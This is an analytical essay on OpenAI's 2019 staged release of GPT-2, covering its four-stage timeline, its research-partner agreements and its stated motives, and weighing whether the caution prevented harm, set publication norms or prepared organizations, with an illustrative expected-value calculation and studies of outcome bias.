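# Judging early AI release caution: harm prevented, norms set, or organizations prepared

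## GPT-2's staged release and three ways to judge it

GPT-2 is a language model that the artificial intelligence company OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. AI researchers at that time usually published their software along with their papers. OpenAI at first published only a small version of GPT-2, citing the danger that people would misuse the larger ones, and released the rest in stages until November. This is an early and much discussed case of release caution, which means withholding, delaying or restricting access to an AI model because of the possible consequences of releasing it.

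People still disagree about whether the caution was a mistake. OpenAI later said it had treated GPT-2 and other systems with caution "disproportionate to their apparent power", in a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who had worked on the release, accused the company of "rewriting history", Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025).

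### The model

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word in a text is. It writes by picking one of the likelier words, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The estimates are determined by numbers called parameters. During training, the model repeatedly guesses the next word in real text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters according to how good the guesses are. The resulting numbers are called weights. A decision to release a model is mostly a decision about its weights, because anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the developer's consent, and the developer has no practical way to get them back.

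*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI built GPT-2. The researchers collected about 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes of text, from web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that users had rated well. They trained four models of different sizes on this text. At first they called only the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-2, but the name soon came to cover all four.

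OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), emphasized the full model's ability to continue a text. Given a few opening lines, the model could write a page or more of coherent text in the same style. The best-known sample began with two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Shevlane recounts in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, that the model continued with a plausible news story. The story included an invented biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, and described the unicorns as having four horns.

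GPT-2 usually needed several tries to produce output of that quality. OpenAI found about half of the samples reasonable on topics common in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. The company had picked the published samples by hand, though it thought they were fairly representative. It also listed typical failures, such as repetition, abrupt changes of topic, and mistakes about the physical world like fires burning under water.

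### Four stages over nine months

In February OpenAI published a paper, the code for generating text, and the weights of the smallest model. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the three larger models. It had not yet announced a schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, so an outsider could have thought the partial release was permanent. The term "staged release" came in May, with the second model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) treated the May announcement as a revision of the company's earlier stance.

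In a staged release, a developer publishes successively larger versions of a model over time and studies the effects of each before releasing the next. The timeline below comes from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process. The originally stated model sizes come from Radford and colleagues.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters as first stated | Parameters as restated | Published with it |
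|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | Paper; code for generating text |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | Sample outputs of all four models; part of the training data; a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | First version of the report; summary of the agreement with research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion (1,542 million) | 1.5 billion (1,558 million) | Updated report; a stronger detector |

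The two columns of sizes describe the same four models. A note in dominikbell's public copy of the *gpt-2* code repository explains that OpenAI had miscounted the parameters. OpenAI used the corrected figures from August on. Writing from 2019 often mixes the two sets, so "345M" and "355M" refer to the same model.

By parameter count, the February release was about 8 percent of the full model, the May release a little under a quarter and the August release half. Ability did not grow in proportion to size. Radford and colleagues tested all four models on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word people can guess only after reading much of the preceding text. The smallest model predicted the word correctly 46 percent of the time, the second 55 percent, the third 60 percent and the full model 63 percent. On this one test, the half-size August model closed most of the gap between the smallest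 and largest models.

The first two GPT-2 models released were also no larger than language models that were already public. The smallest was the same size as OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, and the second was the same size as the largest version of BERT, which Google researchers had released in 2018. The August model was the first to be larger than both. Size is a rough guide to capability, though, because GPT-2 was trained on more varied text than GPT, and BERT was much weaker at writing.

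Between stages, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse, ran its own studies and spoke with outside researchers, then used what it learned to decide on the next release. Shevlane describes this as a feedback loop between the laboratory and the outside world. The considerations OpenAI listed for the May release included how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others might train and publish something similar, what uses had already appeared, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. In August, OpenAI said it expected to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's finding or malicious use of the third model could change the plan.

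Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the four GPT-2 models. The full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10, the third model's 6.72 and the second model's 6.07. OpenAI's November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, gave the small difference between the top two scores as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning suits a staged process, because people could already download the third model and what mattered was how much the full model would add. But if a small increase in persuasiveness is enough to justify each release, a series of small steps can add up to a large change that nobody decided on as a whole.

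The intervals have no fixed length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, estimates that serious research on social effects takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. It also shows how a developer can lose control of the schedule. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. GPT-2's larger weights did not leak, though other groups began replicating the model from the published methods.

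In November, OpenAI released the last of GPT-2's weights, but it did not release all of the training data. It had published a portion of the training text and a list of the thousand websites that supplied most of it. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, notes in its GPT-2 documentation that the training data has never appeared as a dataset people can browse.

### Early access for research partners

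A small number of outside researchers could work with the larger models before the public could. OpenAI announced this partner access in May and named four institutions in August. Researchers at Cornell studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by a language model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies' center on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use GPT-2. A group at the University of Oregon was developing tests for bias in the model's output, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect text from versions of GPT-2 trained further on a specialized subject.

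A partner either signed an agreement and received a model for its own research, or used a secure interface through which it could generate text, or did both. Solaiman and colleagues summarized the agreement's terms:

- The partner could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and could not pass it on.
- It reported to OpenAI every four weeks, and in writing at the end of the evaluation period.
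- It sent OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds.
- The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was narrowly limited.

These are demanding terms for a university, and the negotiations were long. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard form of model sharing would fit every case, and offered their agreement as a template for others to adapt. They also acknowledged that each additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely. By Shevlane's account, OpenAI prioritized limiting the spread of GPT-2 over giving researchers access when the two conflicted. Many researchers without access objected because they considered themselves well placed to study the model's risks.

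### Three standards

Shevlane points out that the release was an experiment both to find out how risky the models were and to try a new way of releasing them. An observer who cares mainly about GPT-2's risks and one who cares mainly about the new procedure can agree on every fact above and still reach opposite conclusions. The first reactions divided in this way. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, a retrospective from a Georgetown University policy research center, reports that many machine-learning researchers saw hype and a departure from scientific openness. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to start developing norms, even if GPT-2 itself was "not especially risky".

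Three standards are in use, often without a name.

**The harm-prevention standard** measures caution by how much harm from that particular model it prevented, or could reasonably have been expected to prevent. Expected harm counts because OpenAI had to decide in February 2019 with the information it had then, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears. The result depends largely on the counterfactual delay, which is how long caution postponed public access to a capability, given what others would have released anyway. If another group would have published an equally able model in June, holding one back until November delays public access to that capability only until June at most.

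**The norm-setting standard** measures caution by its effect on what other developers do and expect of one another. A norm is a pattern of behavior that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think it ought to be followed. Developers can therefore act alike without sharing a norm. For example, a company that keeps its weights secret only to protect its revenue is not following a norm of caution, whatever the effect on the public. By this standard, the staged release of GPT-2 could have been a good decision even if the model was quite harmless.

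Under **the preparation standard**, caution is judged by what the organizations involved learned and whether they used it when stronger models came. The episode counts as a rehearsal, in which a developer practices a decision process while little is at stake so that it can carry out the process when the stakes are high. A developer could meet this standard even if no other developer copied it. A developer that learned a great deal would still fail if it set the lessons aside once they became inconvenient.

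The three standards can give very different verdicts on the last stage of the release. By November 2019, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, other groups had published language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its original plan, to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". If those larger models wrote about as well as GPT-2, the final months of waiting achieved almost nothing under the harm-prevention standard, because anyone who wanted to generate false news could have downloaded another model. Under the norm-setting standard, the same months could count in OpenAI's favor because they gave other developers a finished example to follow. They could also count in its favor under the preparation standard if the people involved learned something from completing the process.

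Some observers judged the release by more than one standard. Chip Huyen, a deep learning engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, "because the work is very easily replicable". Huyen added that it might still be useful as a precedent, because people would come to see it as an option for future projects.

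## What the decision-makers said they wanted

OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2 because it was worried about misuse and wanted AI researchers to start discussing when they should hold work back. It is harder to establish how much each reason counted. Some of the evidence dates from 2019, and the most useful part of that evidence is from the day of the release. The rest is what people remembered up to five years later, when they knew how the episode had turned out.

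### The announcement of 14 February 2019

Both reasons appear in the second paragraph of the announcement. OpenAI wrote that it was not releasing the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". In the next sentence it called the release of a much smaller model "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a product's maker about a flaw first, and publishing it only after the maker has had time to fix it. The comparison is loose, since no single company could have fixed the public's readiness to believe machine-written text.

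In a later passage on policy, OpenAI listed four specific harms: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated production of abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Just before these, it listed four good uses, including writing assistants and translation. OpenAI wrote that it could "anticipate" the good uses and could "also imagine" the bad ones. It did not estimate how likely any bad use was or how much easier GPT-2 would make it.

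After the lists, OpenAI discussed a whole class of technology. It argued that its results, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, meant that fake content and disinformation campaigns were becoming cheaper. It said that political actors were already using automated tools and fake accounts to harass people online, and that researchers should look for better countermeasures. OpenAI also conceded that nobody could control research in these areas without slowing down AI as a whole. It did not claim that withholding GPT-2 would stop disinformation.

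OpenAI's explanation of its release strategy begins with the best-known reason, the concern that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Outsiders focused their arguments on this concern. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching group fast.ai published the day after OpenAI's explanation, quotes that sentence as OpenAI's strategy and argues for release. But OpenAI had written about large language models in general, and its representatives later confirmed that they meant it that way. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, they were more concerned about text generators as a class than about GPT-2. They had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe.

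OpenAI then quoted its Charter, the statement of principles it had adopted nearly a year earlier. In it, the company said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI now described GPT-2 as "potentially representing the early beginnings of such concerns". Because the Charter predates the announcement and the reactions to it, it is good evidence that OpenAI intended to publish less before it had announced a model to apply that intention to. By Shevlane's account, no other prominent AI laboratory was arguing publicly for publishing less at the time. But the reason OpenAI gave was safety and security, so its plan to change how it published still rested on a fear of harm.

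OpenAI called both the decision and its discussion of it an experiment, and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It was more confident that the AI community would "eventually need to tackle the issue of publication norms" in some research areas. This reasoning is a weak case for keeping one particular model from the public, but it makes more sense as a case for trying out a procedure. OpenAI pointed out that biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated responsible publication, and it hoped that GPT-2 would be a case study for a similar debate in AI.

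OpenAI also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and publish its results. It claimed only that its strategy would limit how many organizations could do this at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. Both are effects of delay, but limiting the number of organizations is a form of harm prevention, while people could use the extra time either to prepare for misuse or to agree on how to publish. OpenAI ended by asking governments to track the capabilities and social effects of AI, so that they and the laboratories would have better evidence for publication decisions.

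OpenAI made little effort to control the model it published. It added a line to the software license asking people to use GPT-2 "responsibly" and to label the text they made with it. Shevlane doubts that the line created an enforceable duty and knows of no attempt to enforce it. Any protection the release offered against misuse came from the parts OpenAI withheld.

### The interview on release day

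On the same day, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, and his colleagues Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell recorded a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Many of its listeners were interested in AI policy. The interview is titled *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up…*. Clark and Brundage had also helped write the announcement.

Brundage made the plainest statement about norms. Researchers had kept back models and code before, Brundage said, but OpenAI had explicitly based its decision on the risk of misuse and explained it openly to start a debate. OpenAI had taken "the additional step of trying to establish it as an explicit norm" at AI laboratories. In the announcement, OpenAI had only hoped to provide a case study, which could have led other laboratories to decide that the idea was bad. Trying to establish a norm goes further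 because it means already having a view on what those laboratories should do.

Clark said OpenAI told the press about GPT-2's risks because it knew journalists thought the risks of AI received too little coverage. It also wanted to test what Clark called a hypothesis, that a company's willingness to talk about those risks would lead to a better discussion. Clark compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the grass, a flaw most manufacturers would not mention first in their publicity. The next day, in a message that The Next Web reproduces, Clark wrote that "part of the idea here is to have this conversation", and asked who should assess the risk of a system whose abilities people can discover only by testing it.

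Askell's reason was honesty, since OpenAI did not feel comfortable releasing the model and was telling people so. Askell argued that if a company explains its intentions and reasoning, people who disagree can at least see how it reached the decision. This is a reason to be open about the decision, and it assumes the discomfort was real.

Brundage also gave a reason for that discomfort. Once a developer has trained a system, it is easy to copy, which affects how the developer should release it. GPT-2 was impressive both for its coherent writing and for writing far faster than any person could. Brundage added that the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual progress in AI. That remark fits poorly with OpenAI's later explanation, reported by Fortune (2025), that its staff had been practicing for a sudden leap to human-like AI.

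The speakers gave this interview before they knew how researchers would react or whether anyone would misuse the model, so hindsight cannot have shaped their answers. The interview is still limited evidence, because they were defending a decision in public to an audience likely to welcome talk of norms, and all of them worked on policy. The announcement also carried the names of technical researchers such as Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, whose own reasons are largely missing from the record. An account of OpenAI's motives that relies on policy staff may give norms more weight than the organization as a whole did.

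### What staff remembered later

Shevlane interviewed 42 people in the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, including OpenAI staff, to whom he gave pseudonyms. "Cameron" is a senior member of OpenAI and "Robin" is a member of its policy team. Because their names are hidden, readers can't tell whether they also appear in the public record from release day, so their testimony can't be treated as independent confirmation of that record.

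According to Cameron, OpenAI staff were experimenting with GPT-2 during its development in 2018 when policy staff began asking others whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Many people, including Cameron, were confused by the question, and many were alarmed. Some said "don't release this before the midterms", meaning the US congressional elections of November 2018. Another interviewee mentioned the misinformation that had spread on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections.

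The model kept improving. Around December or January, Cameron used it to generate false news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted samples to colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and the concern grew. The earlier concern about the midterms suggests that people inside OpenAI feared misuse before there was any announcement to justify, though the midterms cannot explain a decision announced in February, three months after the vote.

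Cameron described withholding the model as a response to possible malicious use "but also a symbolic thing". Staff asked themselves, "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" Robin also spoke of "some symbolism". Cameron expected an unpleasant reaction but thought it worth enduring. Progress was fast, Cameron reasoned, and if OpenAI did not begin changing publication norms while this would "seem like a big joke", the field would not be ready to change them five years later, when it would be very important. On this account, the weakness of the case that GPT-2 was dangerous did not count against acting, because it made an early start possible.

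The last motive concerned Google. In late January 2019, about two weeks before the GPT-2 announcement, Google researchers published a post about a related language model, Transformer-XL, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting possible uses. Cameron and others concluded from this that Google was working on the same thing and would not try an unusual release. "We should try and frame this," Cameron recalled thinking. Shevlane points out that going first served both of OpenAI's aims. Withholding a capability achieves little once it is widely available, and the first lab to describe machine-written text to the public has the best chance of setting the terms of the discussion.

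Some of these recollections are more trustworthy than others. The symbolic motive has support from 2019, when OpenAI wrote about publication norms in the announcement and Brundage spoke that same day of establishing one. The Google post is public and dated, but only Cameron's memory connects it to the decision. Wanting to speak before a competitor does not flatter the company much, which makes that motive somewhat more believable. The remark about the joke calls for more caution because Cameron made it in 2020, after many researchers had ridiculed the release, and it presents the ridicule as something OpenAI had foreseen. Cameron was also still arguing for the policy, and predicted that within two years it would look odd that researchers had released everything openly. The closest statement to that remark from 2019 is the admission that the decision might not be right "today".

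A later recollection puts more emphasis on preventing harm. In *Import AI 375*, a special edition of Clark's newsletter, Clark (2024) attributes the partial release to an "inkling" that GPT-2 might be a meaningful change in what AI could do. OpenAI's early research on scaling, the way models improve as developers make them larger, had also led staff to see GPT-2 as a precursor to more powerful models. Clark calls the approach precautionary, says that the misuses had seemed "imminent and significant", and does not list setting a norm among the reasons. But Clark was also making an argument. Clark had come to doubt many proposals for strict AI regulation, and used GPT-2 as a warning against basing policy on confident predictions. A story about excessive fear supports that argument better than one about an experiment in publishing. This does not make either recollection dishonest, since each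 emphasizes the part of a mixed decision that mattered to the speaker at the time.

### Harm first, norms first, or both at once

OpenAI described the methods behind GPT-2, gave journalists early notice and drew attention to an ability that it knew others could reproduce. If it had cared only about preventing harm, it could have kept quiet about the model or delayed the paper. The publicity makes sense only if OpenAI also wanted people to notice and discuss its decision to withhold the model.

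Other evidence suggests that throughout the year OpenAI wanted to prevent harm as well as set norms. If Cameron remembers correctly, staff were privately worried months before the announcement. In May, OpenAI judged that the second model was more open to misuse than the first but substantially less so than the full one, and that many groups could already train something similar. It released the second model on that basis. In August, OpenAI still said that malicious use of the third model could change its plans. It also described staged release combined with research partnerships as a likely foundation for responsible publication.

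A private conversation from June 2019 is also evidence that the misuse argument was not a cover for setting a norm. Clark and some of the GPT-2 paper's authors held a video call with Connor Leahy, a student in Germany who had announced a plan to publish a replication of the full model. By Leahy's account, as Shevlane reports it, Clark made the misuse argument in more detail than the announcement had, citing Russian disinformation on social media during the annexation of Crimea. The argument from norms came from someone outside the company, a researcher named Buck at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Buck told Leahy that GPT-2's direct effects would probably be small. Buck thought the staged release mattered as an early step towards more cautious norms.

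The evidence best supports the joint reading, that OpenAI wanted both to prevent misuse and to set a norm. The norm was that a laboratory should consider misuse before it publishes, and hold back if it is unsure. The two aims would come together because OpenAI could only demonstrate this norm with a model whose risks were in real doubt, as GPT-2's were. OpenAI seems to have withheld the larger weights because it feared misuse, and to have talked about the decision so much because it wanted to set a norm.

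The record doesn't show how much each of the two mattered. It would help to know whether OpenAI would have withheld GPT-2 if nobody had been watching, or if it had felt sure that the model was harmless. No document from 2019 answers either question, and the people involved could now only guess at what they would have done.

### Judging the decision and judging the people who made it

The decision-makers' motives are more useful for judging them than for judging their decision. We judge the people by whether they were honest and careful and had a worthwhile aim, but we judge the decision by its effects, or by the effects one could reasonably have expected. A decision can turn out badly despite good intentions, or well despite bad ones.

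A norm can spread without anyone intending it. The digital rights organization EFF objected to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, noting that Google had published BERT in full less than half a year earlier and that a wave of research had followed. EFF argued that a respected laboratory endangers the norm of open publication when it departs from it on its own. If other companies learned from GPT-2 only that secrecy had become acceptable, the release would have changed their behavior in a way OpenAI had not argued for. Any assessment of the decision should include that change, however sincerely OpenAI wanted a thoughtful debate.

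Clark suspects that GPT-2's slow release made other groups more eager to build and publish models of similar quality, because they wanted to correct a departure from the norm and prove OpenAI wrong. Clark offers no test of this, but if it is true, OpenAI's sincere attempt to limit the spread of such models partly backfired.

Whether a precaution was reasonable depends more on what the decision-makers believed than on what they wanted, and a company that has barely studied the harm it fears is in a weak position, however worried it is. Later testimony is unfavorable to OpenAI's decision on this point, though it doesn't cast doubt on anyone's sincerity. Cameron told Shevlane that in April 2019 a colleague had pointed out, to Cameron's alarm, that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models. Clark likewise wrote that OpenAI had not done enough experiments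 to support each misuse it named. For example, it had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had no experiment behind the claim about impersonation.

Motive does affect the result in one indirect way, because people are unlikely to feel bound by a norm if they believe its first example was an advertisement. That suspicion was common, and KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set it out within weeks of the release. The norm's fate depends on the motive other researchers perceived, whether or not it was the real one. Clark's plan of leading with the leak therefore put the norm at risk. According to The Next Web, researchers ended up arguing about exaggerated headlines instead of the questions OpenAI had hoped to raise.

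The February text also limits what OpenAI and its critics can fairly say afterwards. A company could defend any failed precaution by announcing a new purpose for it. OpenAI did not do this with norms, because it named publication norms as a concern on the first day. Its critics cannot fairly say it claimed GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, since it wrote that it was unsure. But OpenAI should still be judged on harm, because it cited misuse when it withheld the larger models from nearly all outside researchers, which hindered their work. It also did not state in February what result would show that the experiment had failed, so anyone judging it has to supply a standard.

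## Judging by harm prevented

The most obvious way to judge OpenAI's experiment is by whether withholding GPT-2 prevented enough harm to justify keeping a useful model from people who would have used it well. Evidence gathered since 2019 suggests withholding it prevented very little harm. It is harder to say whether OpenAI could reasonably have expected to prevent more, and people often assume that one answer settles both questions.

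### The calculation

The harm-prevention standard comes down to a sum:

*Net value of caution = (expected harm per month of availability × counterfactual delay in months) + harm averted by defenses built during the delay − benefits forgone*

Expected harm per month is the chance that people would seriously misuse the model, multiplied by the damage they would do each month if they did. It includes only the harm that the withheld model would add to what people can already do. A laboratory therefore has to identify an ability of its model that is both risky and not yet widely available, which Shevlane calls the identification problem. GPT-2's fluent writing met that test better than most advances in AI. Its ability to sort and search text could help a government with surveillance, but it did not meet the test because public models such as BERT were already about as good at it.

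The delay ends when anyone publishes a similar model. Defenses count because people can use that time to prepare them. The benefits lost to the delay are easy to overlook because nobody sees the tools that people would have built sooner. In 2026, AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* raised these lost benefits as an objection to keeping a finished model from the public until it passes safety tests. Its author saw big benefits in public deployment and was not sure the downsides outweighed them.

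The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates for GPT-2. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that people would seriously misuse a model, and that they would then do $2 million of harm a month. The expected harm is $200,000 a month. If another group would publish an equally able model five months later, withholding this one prevents $1 million of expected harm. Suppose also that the defenses people build during those five months avert another $100,000 of harm later, and that the public loses $110,000 of benefits a month, or $550,000 in all. The net value of the developer's caution is then $1 million plus $100,000 minus $550,000, or $550,000.

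The table shows the result for other delays and other chances of misuse, with everything else unchanged.

| Chance of serious misuse | 1-month delay | 5-month delay | 9-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | +$110,000 | +$550,000 | +$990,000 |
| 5 percent | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 percent | −$66,000 | −$330,000 | −$594,000 |

Caution is worthwhile here only if the chance of misuse is above 5 percent. Each month of delay adds to both the harm prevented and the benefits lost, so a longer delay increases the public's net gain above that threshold and its net loss below it. The monthly damage from misuse matters as much as the chance of misuse, because the calculation multiplies the two.

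If caution also has a fixed cost, whether it is worthwhile can depend on the length of the delay. Suppose the developer spends $220,000 on staff time and on negotiating with research partners. At a 10 percent chance of misuse, a two-month delay breaks even, while a one-month delay leaves the public $110,000 worse off. A developer whose work others can copy within weeks therefore has a poor case for an elaborate release process, even if its model is dangerous.

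Nobody had reliable figures for GPT-2 in 2019, and they are still unavailable. The calculation still helps identify which facts to look for and which arguments rely on a single term. For example, the argument that anyone could replicate the model concerns the delay, but not how much harm people might do in the meantime.

### Actual harm and expected harm

The actual-harm version of the standard, which counts only what people would in fact have done with the model, often gives a different verdict from the expected-harm version. In the example above, with a 10 percent chance of misuse and a delay of five months, nine times out of ten nobody would have misused the model and the public loses $550,000 of benefits. One time in ten, the delay and the defenses together prevent $11 million of harm. The average is a net gain of $550,000, so delaying is the correct decision, but anyone who counts only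 actual harm will consider it a mistake most of the time.

Psychologists have tested how well people separate the quality of a decision from its result. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reported five experiments in which people judged others' decisions after learning the outcomes. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about medical decisions, including one about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated that decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and the researchers reminded them to judge the thinking behind it.

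The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases. Across all the matched pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. The students rated the successful case higher in 44 percent of pairs, the failed case higher in 9 percent, and the two equally in the rest. When the researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

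The third experiment is the closest to the GPT-2 case because it also gave the outcome of the option a person had turned down. Forty people judged choices between simple gambles, this time on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could have $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300. When he took the $200 and learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, his decision scored 15.1 on average. When he learned that he would have won the $300, it scored 9.3. A roulette wheel determined whether the gamble won, so the result was no evidence about his judgment. Observers of GPT-2 are in a similar position. They know roughly what happened once everyone could download the full model, which OpenAI did not know when it turned down immediate release.

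Baron and Hershey found that outcomes also affect whom people trust. In their fifth experiment, 111 students said whether they would let a classmate choose which of two decks to draw a card from, knowing that each of them would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of colors. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Of the students who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. Of those who read that the classmate had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less. But the losing classmate had made the better decision, because leaving the unknown deck makes more sense after drawing a black card than after drawing a red one.

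The samples were small, and many students remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and showed each person only one outcome. The bias was larger than in the original. Ratings differed between good and bad outcomes by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 among people who had said outcomes should not count.

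In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote of GPT-2 that "the concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight." Critics had wanted the full model released openly at once, when nobody understood what its effects might be. The effects turned out to be "nothing", in Mowshowitz's word, but the purpose of a staged release is to test whether that will be the case while the developer can still turn the system off.

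The argument is strong for February 2019. A developer can publish withheld weights later but can't recall published ones, a difference the simple sum leaves out. If a few months of observation might lower the estimated chance of misuse from 10 percent to 2, or raise it to 30, waiting has some value even when the first estimate is close to the break-even point.

The part about turning the system off fits GPT-2 less well. OpenAI could have ended a partner's access to its hosted interface, but it could not switch off models that people had downloaded. It could only decline to publish the next one. The argument also gets weaker with each stage of the release, because OpenAI can be excused for not knowing in February how people would use a small GPT-2 model, but by August it had half a year of observations.

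Baron and Hershey recognized that outcomes can also be good evidence. If the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision. And when the odds are unknown, each result in a series of similar decisions helps reveal them, just as each card drawn helps reveal the makeup of an unknown deck. In their medical cases, they told people that the risk of death was 8 percent, but nobody could tell OpenAI the risk that people would misuse a language model, so the forecasting method was itself in question.

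A forecast that does not come true should therefore lower trust in the method that produced it, and more so if the forecast was confident. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a forecaster is either accurate or exaggerates every risk tenfold. If the forecaster gives misuse a 10 percent chance, the probability that none occurs is 90 percent if the forecaster is accurate and 99 percent if the forecaster exaggerates, so seeing no misuse is only weak evidence of exaggeration. If the forecast was 70 percent, the probabilities are 30 and 93 percent, so seeing no misuse is about three times as likely if the forecaster exaggerates. Ten separate forecasts of 10 percent, with no misuse in any of the ten cases, are almost as strong evidence of exaggeration as that one confident forecast.

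OpenAI's February announcement was hedged and gave no probabilities, so if we consider only that text, a single harmless model should reduce our confidence in OpenAI's judgment only slightly. But Clark later recalled that the misuses had seemed imminent and significant to the people involved. If so, they were much more confident in private than in public, and they have more to learn from the forecast's failure.

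### How long the delay lasted

Shevlane estimates that it took "about 4 to 7 months" before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. Shevlane does not say in the dissertation which events set that range, but it may reflect the dates of other groups' releases. In late May, by Shevlane's count almost four months after GPT-2 was announced, researchers in Seattle completed Grover, a similar model designed to write news articles. They did not post the largest version publicly, but they sent it to researchers who asked by email, after little more than a web search for the person's name. Two graduate students published a replication of the full GPT-2 in August, and the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September.

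The length of the delay thus depends on what counts as access and what counts as a similar model. The delay was about four months if an impostor could have obtained Grover by email, and about six if the model had to be free for anyone to download. It was seven months if the August replication, which scored slightly below the full GPT-2 on most of the reported tests, was not similar enough. OpenAI withheld its own weights for almost nine months, so roughly the last two did not delay anyone.

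These figures apply to people who needed someone else to publish a model. A group with money could train its own. The training text came from the public web, and Shevlane puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000. One of the students behind the August replication thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000 in a little over a month. OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

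OpenAI's caution mostly delayed people it had less reason to fear. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers into three tiers by skill and resources: curious or ideologically motivated amateurs, programmers able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and highly skilled, well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. They judged the well-funded groups most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but those groups could easily have afforded to train a copy. The amateurs had to wait the full four to seven months, though OpenAI's monitoring suggested that they would have had trouble doing much with the model anyway. Withholding the weights probably mattered most for the programmers, who could have built a spam tool around a free model but might not have spent $50,000 to train their own.

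All these estimates compare OpenAI's actual release with full publication in February. If OpenAI had said nothing about GPT-2, other groups might have needed longer, since they worked from its paper and code. Falling costs would still have ended the delay. Clark doubles a public estimate of GPT-2's training cost to get $100,000 for 2019, and uses the same cautious method to get $500 for 2024. At that price, a hobbyist could have trained such a model within five years, even if every laboratory had cooperated.

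### Misuse found in 2019

Between stages, OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements, and consulted security experts and officials in defense and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues reported in November that they had found no direct misuse of GPT-2 in public forums. They had seen people discuss misusing it, but the participants showed little technical understanding. The researchers attributed these discussions to the press coverage in February and found that they had declined by mid-May. A small number of people had announced explicit plans, but the researchers found no clear sharing of malicious code. Some had talked about using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no evidence that they had written code to do it.

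One likely reason is that GPT-2 was a poor tool for the job. A spammer needs thousands of usable messages without reading each one, so the model's typical output mattered more than the best samples, which the February announcement had emphasized. The researchers noted that getting consistently convincing messages from a language model still took a lot of human supervision.

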